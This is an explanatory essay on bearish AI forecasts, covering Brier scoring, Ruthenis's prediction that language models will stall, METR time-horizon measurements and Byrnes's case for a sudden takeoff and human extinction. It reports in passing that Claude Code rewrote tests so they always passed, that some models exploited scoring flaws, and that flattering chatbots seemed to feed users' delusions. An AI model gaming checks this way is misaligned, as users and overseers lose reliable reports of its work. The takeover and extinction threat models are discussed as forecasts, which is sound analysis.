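# Bear-case forecasts of AI progress and the argument that near-term AI will change less than promised

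## What a bear case claims and how a forecast is scored

A bear case for artificial intelligence is a forecast that AI will advance more slowly, or change the world less, than most people in the field expect. The phrase comes from the stock market, where a bear expects prices to fall and a bull expects them to rise. The bulls on AI include several heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, thinks AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The economist Anton Korinek predicts that general AI, if built, would not eventually reward workers as the Industrial Revolution did. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, cites both men in a report on AI and jobs.

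Bears doubt different parts of this picture. Most of the dispute concerns large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT. LLMs learn to predict text and then usually get further training in following instructions, reasoning and using tools.

### Five separate claims

People who call themselves sceptical about AI may mean any of the following:

1. LLMs will plateau. Their general ability will level off, even if some test scores keep rising.
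2. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is far off. AGI here means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, though forecasters draw the line in different places.
3. Adoption will be slow. Firms, professions and households will need many years to put the technology to use, because they have to reorganise around it.
4. The economic effect will be small. Output, wages and employment will move little.
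5. The danger is small. AI will not cause a catastrophe.

None of these claims is about share prices. The hype cycle, in which expectations of a technology supposedly overshoot, collapse and recover, concerns sentiment and investment, and both can crash while the models keep improving.

The claims in a bear case are less closely linked than they look. Adoption could keep growing even if LLMs plateaued. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), written a week before he joined Anthropic, the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini sketched a future in which LLMs reach their limit within a year or two and companies still build them into more and more products, because the existing models are already useful enough to justify it. AGI could still be near after such a plateau, too, if someone found another method. And wide use can have only a small economic effect, at least for a time.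 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts of the evidence up to December 2025, reported almost a billion users of general-purpose AI. It found no effect on overall employment, only signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing.

The commentator Richard Hanania holds one such mixture. He thinks the optimists have clearly been right that AI would get much better very fast, since people kept naming things AI would never do and AI then did them. But he doubts the prediction that it will transform the economy, and the rapid progress makes it more puzzling to him that he sees neither the growth nor the job losses that were supposed to follow. Thane Ruthenis, in *A Bear Case* (2025), combines the claims almost the other way round, expecting LLMs to stall as a route to AGI, find wide use as tools,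 and eventually be replaced by something lethal.

Of the claims in a bear case, the one about danger is the easiest to separate from the others. *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a forum review of an essay by the economist, raises the possibility that AI will do little to the economy up to the point where it could take over the world. Anyone who believes this would not be reassured by flat productivity figures.

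Another reason to score the claims separately is that some are harder to forecast than others. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that technical progress is more predictable than its social effects. Most observers did not foresee AI companions or the delusions that flattering chatbots seem to feed in some users, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened when the essay came out. On jobs, the Carnegie Endowment similarly separates the question of when AI will do many work tasks reliably from the question of how strongly the economy will create new work. Two people can agree on the first and still disagree about mass unemployment.

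### How developers build and test the models

Whether LLMs will plateau depends on how developers improve them. An LLM is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight. In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network predicts badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model with broad knowledge. For about a decade, most progress came from scaling, which means pretraining larger networks with more data and computing power.

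The next stage is post-training, and the part most relevant to the bear cases is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, its answer earns a reward or a penalty, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the rewarded kind of answer more likely. Sometimes people judge the answers. When an answer is easy to check, as with a sum or a piece of code that has tests, a program can judge it instead, millions of times over. Carlini describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its model R1 this way. It gave an earlier model hard problems, then trained it to do more of what had led to right answers and less of what had led to wrong ones. No comparably easy check exists for a business strategy or a novel, and several bear cases depend on whether skill learned on easily verified tasks carries over to work like that.

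R1 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. The *Safety Report* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and tried to explain the darkness by putting the cube in coffee. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and answered "coffee bean". The extra steps take more computing power each time someone uses the model, but they let a developer improve answers without building a larger network. The *Safety Report* finds that since January 2025 improvements have increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation during use. A forecaster could therefore be right that bigger pretraining runs no longer bring worthwhile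 gains and still be wrong to predict a plateau in AI progress.

An agent is a model that works toward a goal over many steps with little supervision. Developers surround the model with software, called scaffolding, that gives it a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. The agent makes a plan, acts, looks at the result and acts again. An early mistake can spoil all the later steps, which is one reason sceptics focus on agents more than on chatbots.

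A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. By late 2025 leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and above 80% on GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. Such scores tend to overstate how useful a system is in practice. The *Safety Report* calls this the evaluation gap. Some tests are out of date. Others have leaked into the training data, so the model has in effect already seen the questions, and many cover only a narrow kind of task. Bears rely heavily on this gap, with some justification. Their favourite counter-evidence, such as models miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", also has a weakness. Carlini objected to such examples because nobody should judge a tool by the job it does worst, any more than one complains that a calculator makes a poor hammer.

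### Making a forecast checkable

A forecast can be checked if it has a date, a threshold for what counts as coming true, and a judge both sides accept. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in the 1970s that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Carlini recalls that Minsky's tests included reading Shakespeare, greasing a car and playing office politics. The forecast had a date and a rough threshold but no judge, though it didn't need one because it was so far off.

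When the outcome is close, a forecast needs an agreed test for whether it came true. For the question "Will there be AGI by the end of 2025?", one judge might accept a system that passes every professional exam, while another might require a year of unsupervised office work. Without an agreed test, two forecasters can give the same probability and mean different events. Leaving out the date is worse, because "AGI will arrive eventually" can never be shown to be false. "LLMs do not really understand" can't be shown to be false either, unless the person who believes it describes something that a model without understanding could not do.

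Carlini advises sceptics to write down in advance the *minimum* demonstration that would change their minds. A proof of a famous open problem in mathematics would impress anyone, so naming it commits a sceptic to very little. He did roughly this himself in 2021, when he was convinced that a system trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. LLMs passed that limit, and he could see that he had been wrong. He has also offered to write a paper with any sceptic who can set out problems that are trivial for people but that no model will solve in the near future; he gave the models a 70% chance of winning. Carlini concedes that passing several supposed limits does not rule out a larger one ahead, so the burden of proof does not fall only on the bears.

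### The Brier score

Most useful forecasts are probabilities. A single outcome cannot prove a probability right or wrong, but it can be used to score one. The usual score comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters were predicting whatever would score well instead of what they believed.

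For a yes-or-no question the Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions, and lower is better. (Brier's original formula adds up the errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure and makes the worst score 2. The version in common use runs from 0 to 1.) On the question about AGI by the end of 2025, the scores come out like this:

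| Stated probability | Score if the answer is no | Score if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Under the definition of AGI given above, the answer was no. The forecaster who said 5% scores 0.0025, and the one who said 60% scores 0.36.

Because the error is squared, a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Suppose she believes the chance is q but states p. Her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is a penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when p = q. The second term reflects how uncertain the event itself is, which she can't change.

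A score also has to be compared with a baseline. In Brier's example, a forecaster gave ten probabilities of rain, and it rained three times. She scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. Someone who knew only how often it rained and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the gap between the two scores measures her skill. Weather forecasters can take this baseline from long records, but there are no past arrivals of AGI to count, and a first arrival can happen only once. The best available comparison is usually between people who gave different answers to the same question.

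### Why "not this year" is an easy win

Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already. A bear who predicts every January that it will not arrive that year has a 90% chance of being right each time, and a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of being right ten years in a row. This is true even if the bear believes AGI is impossible and so is badly wrong about the risk. After ten correct forecasts, the chance that AGI arrives in the eleventh year is still 10%.

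The decade of correct predictions is some evidence. Suppose an observer starts undecided between two views, one putting the yearly chance of the event at 10% and the other at 1%. Ten years without the event are 35% likely on the first view and about 90% likely on the second, so her confidence in the second should rise from 50% to about 72%. Her estimate for the eleventh year falls from 5.5% to about 3.5%. That is a modest shift for ten correct predictions, and it assumes the yearly chance stays constant. If the chance grows as the technology improves, the early years are even weaker evidence about the later ones.

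Even with the Brier score, this problem takes a long time to correct. In each year without AGI, the bear who says 0% scores a perfect 0, while a forecaster who honestly says 10% scores 0.01. The bear stays ahead until the year AGI arrives, when he scores 1 and she scores 0.81. If the true chance is 10% a year, his expected score is 0.10 and hers is 0.09, a difference that would take a great many forecasts to detect. Asking more experts may not help much either. If ten commentators all follow the rule that new technologies disappoint, their agreement amounts to one piece of evidence.

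Bulls also make predictions that are easy to get right, such as "The models will score higher on benchmarks next year." That has been a very safe prediction for some time, but getting it right settles little about AGI or the economy.

Harder questions reveal differences between forecasters sooner. In an exercise he discussed in *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), Carlini asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, on topics from laundry robots to the valuations of AI companies. When the answer was a quantity, he asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain it. A well-calibrated reader should miss about one time in ten, while someone who is too sure of a slowdown or a boom will miss far more often. In his essay on the future of AI, he also described early signs of a plateau in LLMs. He expected that a plateau would bring more models over the next few years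 that cost far more than their predecessors and were only slightly better, and perhaps a drop in funding within a year or two. Such a forecast can prove wrong long before anyone has to agree on whether AGI has arrived.

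## Ruthenis's forecast that language models will stall short of general intelligence

Carlini treated a plateau as one possibility among several, but Thane Ruthenis predicted one in *A Bear Case*, which he wrote in March 2025. Ruthenis works on the theory of how intelligent agents reason and posts on the forum LessWrong. In the comments, he said he was about 80% confident in his forecast. OpenAI had just released GPT-4.5, and Elon Musk's company xAI had released Grok 3. Both looked to Ruthenis like small improvements for large investments.

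Ruthenis expects progress to continue. He forecasts that by the 2030s, the spread of LLMs as tools will have eliminated a few narrow jobs or reduced them to supervising an LLM. But he doesn't expect LLMs to become AGI, by which he roughly means a system that can act and innovate on its own. He also doesn't expect them to become agents that can take on a broad range of work, or engineers that can do the work of ten people unsupervised. He thinks those will require a different approach to AI, which he expects to be fatal to humanity.

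### Predicting text better without becoming more useful

A scaling law is an observed pattern in which a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers scale the model up. Ruthenis accepts these laws but doubts that this error is the quantity people care about.

That quantity is perplexity. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, the same as guessing at random among ten equally likely words. If the figure drops to 9, the model has improved, but the number doesn't show whether it has learned to follow arguments or memorised more place names. Ruthenis thinks memorising is usually the easier way to lower the figure, so he expects bigger models to keep improving in ways that have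 less and less to do with getting smarter.

One commenter argued the opposite. People who plan, reflect and correct themselves wrote the text that LLMs train on, so a model that predicts it well enough must have something like those abilities. Learning a general procedure also tends to be easier than memorising. For example, models learn an approximate method of addition instead of storing every sum. Ruthenis granted that a perfect predictor would have to plan as the people who wrote the text do, but he doubted that developers could afford to get anywhere near perfection this way. After the large jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, he had expected GPT-4 to show the ability to pursue goals if bigger models were going to gain it, and it didn't.

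Another commenter replied that a model can have an ability that nobody has yet found a way to bring out. LLMs seemed to lack long, self-correcting reasoning until developers trained for it, and afterwards 1,000 worked examples were enough to produce it in a model that had lacked it. Ruthenis answered that there had been early hints of reasoning, because telling a model to think step by step had always helped, whereas no similar trick made a model a better agent. That difference is real, but the argument rests on what people had failed to find by March 2025, and the reasoning example shows how quickly such an argument can go out of date.

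### Skills that a program can check

Ruthenis predicts that reinforcement learning, the obvious way around a plateau in pretraining, will turn LLMs into reliable tools for fixed tasks, but that the skill won't carry over to anything hard to check. Developers can use another AI model to judge outputs or let the model reason for longer, but he expects each to give a one-off improvement.

Ruthenis thinks that even in mathematics and programming, which look well suited to reinforcement learning, much of the work is hard to check. A computer can verify that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that a conjecture is useful or that a subproblem deserves a month of work. It can confirm that code passes its tests, but models sometimes write code that passes without doing what the user intended. Ruthenis cites complaints that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had rewritten tests so that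 they would always pass.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects AGI much sooner, thought training on long tasks would teach the unmeasured skills indirectly. For example, a model has to develop a sense of which lemmas matter to prove a theorem that takes months of exploration, even though it can prove a list of short lemmas without one.

Ruthenis argued that reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that already happen occasionally. Suppose a proof takes 40 good choices in a row and the model gets each one right half the time. It will succeed about once in a trillion attempts, so there is nothing to reward. The suggested remedy was a curriculum that starts with short problems and lengthens them every few months. With only ten such choices, the same model succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, which is often enough to learn from. If training on short problems raises its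 success on each choice to 90%, it will complete the 40-choice proof in about 1.5% of attempts.

Ruthenis predicted that the curriculum would somehow fail too. He thinks an LLM represents a problem as an overlap of memorised templates, while a person builds a compact picture of it from first principles. He also thinks this kind of training only draws out what is already in the model. The arithmetic above assumes instead that skill at each choice transfers from short problems to long ones. This prediction is the most testable part of his case, because if he is right, the length of task that models can handle should stop growing even as developers train on longer ones.

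### Scattered competence and the user's share of the work

People often call the abilities of LLMs jagged, meaning very good at some tasks and very bad at others. Ruthenis thinks this unevenness is unlike the human blind spots that defenders of LLMs compare it to, because an LLM can succeed at one task and fail at another so similar that anyone who can do the first can do the second. He pictures an LLM's competence as limited to problems whose solutions were in its training data and problems close to them. He argues that LLMs seem to generalise more widely than this because nobody has a good idea of what the data contain.

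This theory is hard to disprove because, whenever a model solves a surprising problem, a defender can say that something close to it must have been in the training data. A fair test needs problems that did not exist when training ended. Ruthenis himself suggested one such test, which is to have models play video games released after their training data cutoff.

Ruthenis has a separate explanation for why LLMs impress people in conversation, which he calls *eisegesis*, or reading one's own ideas into a text. Someone brainstorming with an LLM gets a dozen suggestions, drops the bad ones, interprets a vague one generously and follows it up. Choosing one suggestion out of sixteen adds only four bits of information, far less than the model's pages of text contain. But the choice may be the hard part, and Ruthenis thinks a model left alone picks the good idea no more often than chance. He also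 suspects that people mistake an appealing personality for intelligence. At first he found the reports of Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for searching and summarising the web, dense and insightful. Once he got used to the style he found them padded, and on subjects he knew well he would rather have written the report himself than corrected it.

A researcher in the comments said that LLMs had been useless for their mathematical work from 2022 to 2024, but that newer models helped. Getting back into a project had taken days, and Claude 3.7 made it much faster by answering questions about a large pile of notes. When given the notes and asked for definitions, a theorem and a proof, Claude 4 often got one or two sound steps beyond them before going wrong. OpenAI's o3-pro was better at writing false proofs that looked right, though it sometimes supplied exactly the missing idea. Generous reading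 may help explain why a vague suggestion seems useful, but it doesn't explain why many of the formulas were correct.

Ruthenis replied that he would have expected models to get better at handling existing notes, but admitted that he hadn't said so in advance. He would worry when models began to produce and develop new ideas on their own. Although he was 80% confident in his forecast, he conceded that this ability might be growing exponentially from a low base, in which case LLMs could be superhuman at it by about 2030.

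### Losing the thread on long tasks

Ruthenis's last argument against LLMs is that they struggle as agents on long projects, which gradually turn into something no template covers. The codebase acquires its own conventions, earlier decisions constrain later ones, and whoever does the work must keep the goal in view throughout. In early 2025, software agents broke down once a codebase grew complicated, and agents playing games got stuck in loops. Ruthenis had expected reasoning models to learn a general method for thinking productively for as long as necessary. Instead, each new model seemed to reason usefully for a somewhat longer fixed stretch, and he expected every extension to require steeply more computing power.

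A commenter who shared Ruthenis's doubts about LLMs explained their weakness differently. Suppose Alice is halfway through a project and her employer replaces her with Bob, a capable stranger. If Bob can carry on after a brief look at her notes, the commenter expected future LLMs to manage that kind of project, however long it takes. The commenter expected them to struggle with work that depends on hundreds of connected details found nowhere on the internet, which a person absorbs over weeks but an LLM has to fit into its input. (Whether models can learn on the job is disputed separately.) Ruthenis agreed, but doubted that many real projects are so easy to hand over.

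The best-known measurement of how well models handle longer tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR takes software tasks, estimates how long a human expert needs for each, and records how often a model succeeds. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Ruthenis, who had looked at this work before he finished his essay, objected that METR's test environments were much tidier than real workplaces and so left out the complications he thinks models will be unable to handle.

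Even so, the horizons grew faster than well-informed people expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster who now works at METR revisits predictions made on 14 January 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours. A month later, the full-year forecasts for software engineering seemed much too conservative. METR put Opus 4.6 at about 14 hours. In the discussion under *METR's 14h 50% Horizon Impacts The Economy More Than ASI*, one commenter dismissed that figure as noise, arguing that the new model was plainly not three times as good as the old one and that METR had warned it was running out of tasks. Another found that Opus 4.6, unlike earlier models, worked like a junior engineer.

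The warning deserves weight because when a model passes nearly everything in a test suite, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of the longest tasks, and a little luck on those can shift the estimate by hours. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, Kwa, a METR researcher, also calls horizons at success rates other than 50% "kind of fake". The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 20% and 80% horizons can't vary independently, and their product always equals the square of the 50% horizon. If a model succeeds half the time at five hours and 80% of the time at one hour, the formula puts its 20% horizon at 25 hours, even if no one has tested it on a task that long.

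Growth in the horizons counts against Ruthenis's claim that agents were making almost no progress, but the differences between types of task are more favourable to him. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon for easily checked software work at around 20 times the figure on METR's suite. For tasks picked at random from the daily work of AI companies, the horizon is shorter than on METR's suite. A model with a five-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore complete a checkable project that would take a person 100 hours, yet fail at ordinary jobs that take less than five. Redwood's analyst had expected the gap to be about fourfold. Such a wide gap would be expected if reinforcement learning works best where a program can mark the answer. Ruthenis was right about that, though he underestimated how large a checkable project can be.

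Programmers' experience in the winter of 2025–26 fit the same pattern. One worked out a specification, a design and a step-by-step plan with Opus 4.5, then tried to have it build a note-taking app from scratch. The programmer still had to find the bugs by hand and saw no real progress since August. Another, working in a million-line codebase, had the same model convert about 2,000 lines of tests from one framework to another. The model needed little help with this task, which is precisely specified and produces a result that either runs or doesn't.

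Kwa also points out that a longer horizon does not translate directly into faster work, because people still spend time writing instructions, waiting, and checking the results. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made research engineers about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, and a few months later about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic. At 1.6 times the speed, eight hours of engineering takes five. This is a big gain from a tool, but far short of the tenfold engineer who needs no supervision.

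### Benchmarks that keep falling and innovations that add up

Several commenters argued against the forecast by citing AI's record on tests. One wrote that people keep designing tests that are supposed to require real intelligence, and AI keeps beating them within about a year. If LLMs can't generalise, the commenter argued, somebody should be able to write a test that they go on failing. Another commenter replied that test designers favour short, self-contained questions that a program can mark, and that LLMs can train for exactly those questions. This commenter suggested harder tests, such as playing unfamiliar games against average people, finding and finishing jobs on a freelancing site, or enrolling in a remote university and trying to graduate. Somebody working on METR's time-horizon paper agreed that the paper lacked such tasks and wanted to measure the first two.

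Believers in LLMs most often cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. Earlier models had failed it so badly that many people thought it marked a basic limit of the technology, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well. Another sceptic on LessWrong thought this showed less than it seemed to. o3 did worse on larger grids even when the rule was no harder, which suggested that the main obstacle had been perceiving the grids rather than reasoning about them. On that reading, o3 had improved a little, as new models usually do, without gaining a new kind of ability. But the argument also weakens the bear case, because the earlier failures would then not be evidence that LLMs can't reason.

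A different objection was that progress doesn't need a breakthrough. In the nanoGPT speedrun, for example, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, contestants had cut the training time by a factor of 15 with 21 separate innovations, affecting nearly every part of the system. Each innovation sped up training by only about 14% on average. Perhaps AGI will arrive the same way, with no single step that anyone would call a new approach.

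Ruthenis replied that technology doesn't develop that way. Evolution can turn one organism into another by small changes because every organism has a genome to adjust, but inventors have nothing equivalent. Nobody got to the airplane by improving carriages. His example from AI was the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, which appeared in 2017. Kwa answered that the transformer was the product of many steps. Others noted that its central mechanism, attention, had appeared three years earlier and that older designs also had scaling laws. Kwa added that a graph of prediction error over time shows no sudden drop when transformers arrive, at most a change of slope.

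Ruthenis withdrew the claim that no continuous path connects one technology to another. He kept a narrower claim, that the best technology of one period often descends from something other than the best of the period before. Cars, for example, did not come from breeding better horses. The other side accepted this. The point about history is reasonable, but he can't use it to show that LLMs will stall. For that he still needs his arguments about what LLMs are unable to learn.

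One commenter accepted nearly all of those arguments but still expected human-level AI fairly soon. The commenter compared an LLM to a brilliant person with severe amnesia who can't stay on task. On this view, the model is already intelligent enough and lacks only a memory and a way to manage its attention, both of which engineers can build around it. Ruthenis had already dismissed such additions, writing that if LLMs contained the seed of a general agent, the crude scaffolding of early 2023 would have revealed it. That test is too severe, because a person with amnesia would also have failed it.

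### Has AI solved mathematics?

Ruthenis made one explicit exception to his forecast. He didn't expect more reasoning to lead to AI solving mathematics, but if it did, he could not say what would follow, and his other predictions might no longer hold. He added in the comments that it would be a big deal if models could tackle the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. He was sceptical that the method would scale that far. When somebody asked what would change his mind, his list included a model "scoring well on the Millennium Prize Benchmark".

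On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that an internal system proved that such a flow can develop a singularity in finite time. The company published the proof with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A Lean check rules out gaps in the reasoning if the formal statement matches the original problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes 10,000 autonomous agents running on an unreleased model, with OpenAI's mathematicians directing them.

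It is disputed how much the agents relied on other people's work. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that OpenAI started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. The rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had made progress with the help of LLMs but had not yet published. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI learned of their work and then concentrated on "forcing", an often neglected part of the official problem that allows an outside push on the fluid. OpenAI has denied the allegations about where the proof came from, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

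Smithsonian Magazine also notes that earlier in 2026 an OpenAI model had already solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and Alpöge had used an Anthropic model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture.

Whether this triggers the exception depends on what it means to solve mathematics. If it means that AI can settle almost any well-posed question, then solving one of the six prize problems that remained open is not enough. Much about the case fits Ruthenis's theory. People had written down the exact question long before, a computer could check the answer, and mathematicians were in charge. He thinks LLMs can't choose a fruitful direction, and a rumour that somebody else has succeeded is a valuable hint about direction. The practical consequences may also be slight. Cook points out in *Navier-Stokes in the news* that the problem concerns theoretical properties of little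 practical interest, since engineers have solved the equations numerically for decades.

But Ruthenis had doubted that the method would solve problems this hard, and on the evidence so far he was wrong. The exception he allowed for has not been fully met, but it is close enough that his original 80% now needs a new argument to support it.

### Grading the predictions

Not all of Ruthenis's predictions have dates, and some lack a clear threshold. The table lists the ones that events have at least partly tested.

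| Prediction | Due | Outcome so far | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 improves on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 did on GPT-4, and the steps stay small through GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 | With each release, up to about 2029 | Coding ability rose fast from 2025, largely through reinforcement learning | Wrong about models as a whole, unsettled for pretraining alone |
| Models probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | End of 2025 | Models missed the date; its hardest tier fell in September 2026 | Missed, by expecting too much |
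| Rival views lose their plausibility | End of 2025 | Ruthenis himself still gave them about 20% in September 2025 | Wrong |
| Reports of discoveries by AI turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked | No date | Some did; several results in mathematics look genuine | Right about some, wrong as a rule |
| Training on longer and longer tasks stops working | No date | Time horizons grew until METR began to run out of tasks | Wrong so far |
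| LLMs yield no broad-scope agents and no autonomous tenfold engineers | 2030s | Engineers at leading labs worked about 1.6 times as fast in early 2026 | Open |

The first row is hard to grade because the names of models don't track their size. Ruthenis used GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 as labels for models with roughly 1,000 and 10,000 times the effective computing power of GPT-4, counting gains in efficiency, and outsiders can't measure effective computing power. He also noted that OpenAI planned to put the name GPT-5 on a combination of its existing products. If he was predicting only what larger pretraining runs would achieve, he may still turn out to be right. But he had forecast that users would see subtle improvements and meaningless jumps in test scores, which doesn't match Willison's account in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*. Willison writes that in 2023 it was fair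 to say LLMs wrote garbage code, but by 2026 he expected nobody to be able to deny that the code was good. He credits the reasoning models of 2025, which developers trained on code.

Ruthenis had good grounds to doubt claims of AI discoveries after examining three reports from early 2025. In one, most of the gains came from models exploiting flaws in the scoring. In another, scientists had chosen a problem they knew was ready to be solved, then picked the right hypothesis from several that the AI offered. The third system produced research plans that left the hard step for the reader to work out. Such problems continued for a while. An AI system's solution to one of Erdős's problems, number 897, turned out to match one already in print. Shortly afterwards, an AI solved number 728 more or less by itself, and the mathematician Terence Tao called that a milestone because nobody had found the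 result in the existing literature. By then, it was wrong to assume that every such report would prove unfounded.

Ruthenis also named three things that he was 95% confident AI would not do by the end of 2025, if his general picture was right: consistently suggest useful and surprising directions for his own research, play games like *Pokémon* competently without training on games, and stop falling for the whole class of trick questions such as counting the letters in "strawberry". Only he could judge the first. For the other two, he required that the skill come purely from larger pretraining runs and from practice on easily checked tasks, and nobody outside a lab could confirm that.

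His list of what would change his mind has a similar weakness. It includes models that run large software projects unaided and competent people who take direction from AI on business and research. A commenter objected that these amount to AGI itself and that the list has no intermediate steps, and Ruthenis agreed. Carlini's advice was to name the smallest demonstration that would change one's mind.

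Ruthenis returned to the subject in September 2025, a year before the Navier–Stokes announcement, in a comment on Zvi (2025), *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*. He had spent months using o3 for math research and Claude Opus 4.1 for coding, and both had done worse than he expected. He was surer than ever that LLMs would not scale to AGI, but he still put about 20% on their becoming transformative or catastrophic, the same probability he had given the alternatives in March.

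## The claim that everyone dies within a year of a breakthrough

Ruthenis expects LLMs to stall short of general intelligence, but near the end of *A Bear Case* he predicts that someone will find a different approach to AI, probably in the 2030s, and adds, "By default, everyone will die in <1 year after that." The essay doesn't argue for this claim, so the reasoning has to come from one of his earlier posts and from other people who share his outlook.

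### What the claim says

Ruthenis counts any advance that produces AGI in his sense as the breakthrough. It could be a slight change to the design of LLMs or something entirely new, such as a system that combines neural networks with explicit logical rules, and it could come from a large lab or a start-up. In March 2025 he thought that few insights were still missing and guessed that people would need 5 to 15 years to find them.

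He doesn't say when the year begins. If it begins when somebody publishes the new idea, that idea would have to lead to a lethal system in much less time than the six years or so between the transformer and GPT-4. If it begins when a system first shows general intelligence, the claim is easier to believe, because most of the engineering is already done.

"By default" means that nobody does anything to prevent everyone from dying. People could try to prevent it by solving alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that people would endorse, or by enforcing a ban on building such systems. If either happened and everyone survived, that would not refute Ruthenis's claim.

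The claim is also hard to score, because nobody would be alive to confirm it if it came true. If it is false, people could know within a year of the breakthrough, as long as they agreed that it was the breakthrough Ruthenis meant and that nobody had intervened. His 80% applied to his forecast as a whole, and he gave no separate figure for this claim.

### Doubting LLMs without doubting the danger

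Ruthenis isn't alone in doubting LLMs while fearing AGI. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* argues that LLMs are unlikely to lead to AGI, with perhaps a 20% chance that further scaling brings the improvements supporters of scaling expect. The essay still discusses how to prepare for AGI. It describes the extra time as welcome but raises the concern that after a crash in AI investment, people will dismiss warnings about AGI as marketing.

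Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety and the algorithms of the brain, holds a similar mix of views. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence, meaning AI that can figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Byrnes thinks LLMs will never get there but something else will, probably in 5 to 25 years. Even if it took 25, he writes, he would be more likely to die from superintelligence than from all other causes combined.

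Byrnes also sees a practical risk in warnings that focus on LLMs. Some researchers are trying to replace LLMs with a more powerful kind of AI, and he considers their work the most dangerous in the field. When campaigners attack LLMs, these researchers can sincerely say that they dislike LLMs too.

Doubt about LLMs can still reasonably change an estimate of *when* AGI will arrive. In the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1*, one commenter said it would be a big relief if LLMs were a dead end. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its core algorithm, and the commenter doubted that anyone would find it in the next ten years. Another commenter answered that the experiments had only just become affordable. A training run of 3 × 10²³ operations, very roughly what a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030. But the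 same commenter thought that such arguments, without LLMs, justified at most about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years.

### Byrnes's argument for a sudden takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and "foom" is slang for a very abrupt takeoff. Three months after Ruthenis's essay, Byrnes published his case for foom, which covers much of what the essay leaves out.

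Byrnes starts from the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts with almost no knowledge and learns everything from vision to running a company. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and evolution changed it little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this brain invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes infers that a fairly simple method of general learning exists, that LLMs lack it, and that somebody will eventually discover it.

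Such a method would change how AI enters new fields. A person fumbling with the controls of an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better within hours, and nobody has to run a research project first. Byrnes expects a single AGI design to learn robotics, industrial design or any other job in the same way.

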